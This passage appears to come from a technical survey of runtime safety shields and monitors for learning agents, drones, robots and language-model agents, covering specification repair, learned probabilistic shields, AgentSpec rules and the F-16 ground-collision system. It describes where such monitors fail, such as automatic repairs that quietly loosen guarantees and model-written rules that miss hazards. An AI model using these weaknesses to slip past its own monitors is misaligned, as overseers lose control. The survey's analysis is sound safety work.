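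Georgescu and colleagues report no repair times, but they warn that the repeated learning and checking could become a bottleneck for large specifications. A game can be paused during a repair, but in a real mine the water would keep rising while the agent was stopped.

Repairs only loosen the guarantees. Progent would hold such changes for approval, but this system makes them automatically and has no step for restoring a guarantee later. One faulty gauge reading that showed oxygen falling too fast could permanently end the duty to rescue the deepest divers, unless an operator found the mistake in the system's readable record of repairs and reversed it.

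### Estimating risk while the agent learns

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is about environments that involve chance, where no shield can rule out every violation. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the shield's designers know which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are. The program counts the outcomes as the agent learns and calculates a range for each probability. By default, it recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

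The shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95 percent probability, assuming the worst probabilities within the ranges. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest. At first it mostly uses this fallback, because almost nothing is known and every action looks dangerous.

Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times in five simulated environments. They compared the learned shield with an unshielded agent, which lost reward for violations, and with an ideal shield that used the true probabilities. In most environments, the learned shield led to about as many violations during training as the ideal one. In an environment where the agent had to pass checkpoints near a gravity well, 99.2 percent of the final controller's episodes were unsafe without a shield, compared with 3.9 percent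 with the learned shield and 4.5 percent with the ideal one. In another environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a risky one that gave more reward. After training, 40.1 percent of the unshielded agent's episodes were unsafe. The shielded agent had no unsafe episodes but received about half as much reward.

That result depended on the shield's lookahead. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road. The roads are 100 steps long, so some of the danger was beyond that range.

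Updating the shield was the most computationally demanding part of the method, although Brorholt and colleagues do not say how long it took. More frequent updates did not always help. The table compares the gravity well with an environment in which an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random.

| Episodes between updates | Unsafe episodes, aircraft | Unsafe episodes, gravity well | Reward, gravity well |
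|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 0.0% | −2.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.9% | 8.3 |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 8.2% | 12.9 |

Frequent updates produced an agent that stayed safe but achieved very little near the gravity well, and they made the final controller less safe in the aircraft environment. One likely reason is that an early shield is based on few observations and can commit the agent to a poor route before it has found a better one. The first update also disrupted learning in three environments. The new shield allowed such different actions that the agent had to adapt again, so the reward dropped before recovering.

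### Why learned shields are weakest where the agent has not been

A shield that learns from an agent's history has little or no information about actions the agent has rarely tried, so it can allow unsafe ones or block safe ones.

The shield of Brorholt and colleagues assumes the worst by default. Suppose an action may cause a fall, and nothing is known about how often. With the default settings and the widest possible starting range, the highest probability that the program considers possible after *N* trials without a fall is

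10/(10 + *N*).

This reaches 5 percent only after 190 trials. Until then, an action that never causes a fall may look as bad as one that often does. If the shield blocks both, the agent never collects the trials needed to distinguish them.

This caution can make the agent less safe. In the aircraft environment, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often, so the estimates for that route became precise. The estimates for a safer route remained uncertain, so the shield rated that route as worse and kept the agent on the first one. A shield that assumes the best probabilities within the ranges avoids this problem, as does the automaton of Waga and colleagues, which allows any untried action. But the agent can then discover that an untried action is dangerous only by taking it.

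Brorholt and colleagues compromise by letting the agent explore outside the shield. At each step, it has a 5 percent chance of picking an action at random from all those available, including blocked ones. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent failed to find better routes in two of the five environments. This rate of unprotected actions is acceptable in a simulation but would be too dangerous for a delivery robot near a staircase.

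Specification repair has a similar weakness, because it keeps every assumption until an event contradicts it. An agent that has never encountered methane and high water together has no reason to revise the rule about them. More data from the same routine doesn't help, since the shield affects which situations the agent reaches.

### New missions for drones in flight

In Zudaire and colleagues' experiments, an operator, rather than the drone, revises the rules. The operator writes a new mission during the flight, and a laptop on the ground constructs a controller that carries out the change. In the motivating example, a drone is patrolling at high altitude when a person in a red jacket goes missing nearby. The new mission requires a lower altitude, a camera that points straight down and software that detects red. The operator also specifies conditions for the change, such as not loading the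 new software while the camera is in use.

The drone keeps flying while the new controller is being built, so its next action depends on where it is when the controller is ready. In a worked example, a drone is carrying two packages to location C when the operator changes the delivery addresses. If it reaches C before the new controller is ready, it drops both packages there under the old mission. Otherwise, it keeps them on board because the new mission no longer allows it to drop them there.

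Suppose the new mission also forbids carrying three packages at once. Under the new mission, the drone would have to keep its two packages at C and pick up a third, which would break this rule. The controller therefore delays the change until the drone has delivered the two packages and collected the third under the old mission.

The controller works with a grid of locations, and a new mission may also need a different grid, with cells of a different size or a larger area. The drone can switch grids only at a location that both contain, because otherwise the new controller could not locate the drone. If an event occurs that the current controller has no response for, the drone switches to a fallback controller prepared in advance. Georgescu and colleagues would instead pause and repair the specification, but a drone in the air may not have time for that.

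Zudaire and colleagues flew some of the missions on a real Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadcopter, with a Raspberry Pi computer mounted on top. In one mission, the drone was patrolling two areas when the operator assigned it two others and moved the no-fly zone to the side where it had been flying. The old and new missions could not both apply, so a separate rule restricted the drone to one end of the grid during the change. Other tests used a simulator for a fixed-wing aircraft and another quadcopter. The maps had between 48 and 1,834 locations.

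Zudaire and colleagues checked informally that the flights matched the intended behaviour. The mathematical guarantee covers the sequence of events, such as arriving at a location or releasing a package, and assumes that the drone reaches the locations it is sent to. The flights are evidence that the approach can work on cheap hardware, but a handful of successes gives little indication of how often a gust of wind or a lost signal would break that assumption.

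### Adding goals while a robot works

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that accepts new goals while a robot is running, so the operator can add a goal without drawing up a whole new mission. The demonstration uses a simulated robot that moves around a grid and collects rewards. A user can add walls that the robot must not hit and coloured tiles that it must keep visiting.

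The shield can enforce liveness goals because it influences which action the robot takes. It starts from the controller's probabilities for each action and sets the probability of any unsafe action to zero. For a goal such as visiting the charging station, it counts how many times the robot could have moved toward the station but did not. It multiplies this count by a strength γ, adds the result to the probability of moving toward the station, and then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1.

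Suppose the controller moves toward the station with probability 0.1 and takes an alternative action with probability 0.9. If γ is 0.1, the probability of moving toward the station rises to 0.4 after five missed chances. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield removes the alternative after 170 missed chances, and the robot has to move toward the station. If the user raises γ to 1 because the battery is low, this happens after 17 missed chances. A low γ keeps the robot's behaviour close to the controller's own choices.

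The shield stores a list of required and forbidden moves for each goal, so it can often add a goal by combining lists instead of starting again. It can also remove a move that a failed motor has made impossible. The guarantee still holds only if the robot is in a state from which it can meet all the goals together. Anand and colleagues point out that this is usually true when the new goal is a place to visit, since most robots can go back the way they came. But a new wall may cut the robot off from a place it still has to visit.

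### Fixed rules for household robots and cars

AgentSpec, published at the software-engineering conference ICSE in 2026, is a rule language for agents that run on language models. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. People write most of the rules before the agent starts, but the developers, Wang, Poskitt and Sun, also tested rules written by OpenAI's o1 model.

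Hand-written rules prevented every hazardous action in the tests with embodied agents, which are language models that direct a robot. They also kept self-driving cars within the traffic laws in every scenario. Rules written by the language model o1 missed about 29 percent of the embodied agents' hazardous actions, though about 96 percent of the actions they flagged were hazardous. The o1 rules prevented the cars from breaking the law in five of eight driving scenarios.

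A newer model might write better rules, but the gap still shows why a language model that revises rules during a run needs an independent check. A rule that never triggers causes no conflicts or complaints, so a hazard it should have covered may go unnoticed until it does harm.

### Ground-collision avoidance on F-16s

The United States Air Force has used a monitor of this general kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. The monitor, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls it upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

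The system waits until the last moment at which this manoeuvre would still work, because fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The design resembles a Simplex switch with a single trusted manoeuvre as its fallback. It also resembles the privacy enforcer that deletes data just before the deadline, except that a late command here would be fatal.

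The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In one case, shown in a cockpit recording made public in 2016, a student lost consciousness during a hard turn and the aircraft dived toward the ground until the system pulled it up. These saves are stronger evidence than a simulation because the aircraft, the terrain and the pilots' mistakes were real. However, they are not a controlled trial, since a conscious pilot might have recovered without help.

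The rule on the F-16 stays the same during a flight, so the system's record is not evidence about monitors that revise their own rules. Revision would also be harder because the system waits until the last moment to act. If a new rule raised the minimum height by 50 metres just as the system was about to act, the aircraft would descend up to 50 metres below the new limit before climbing.
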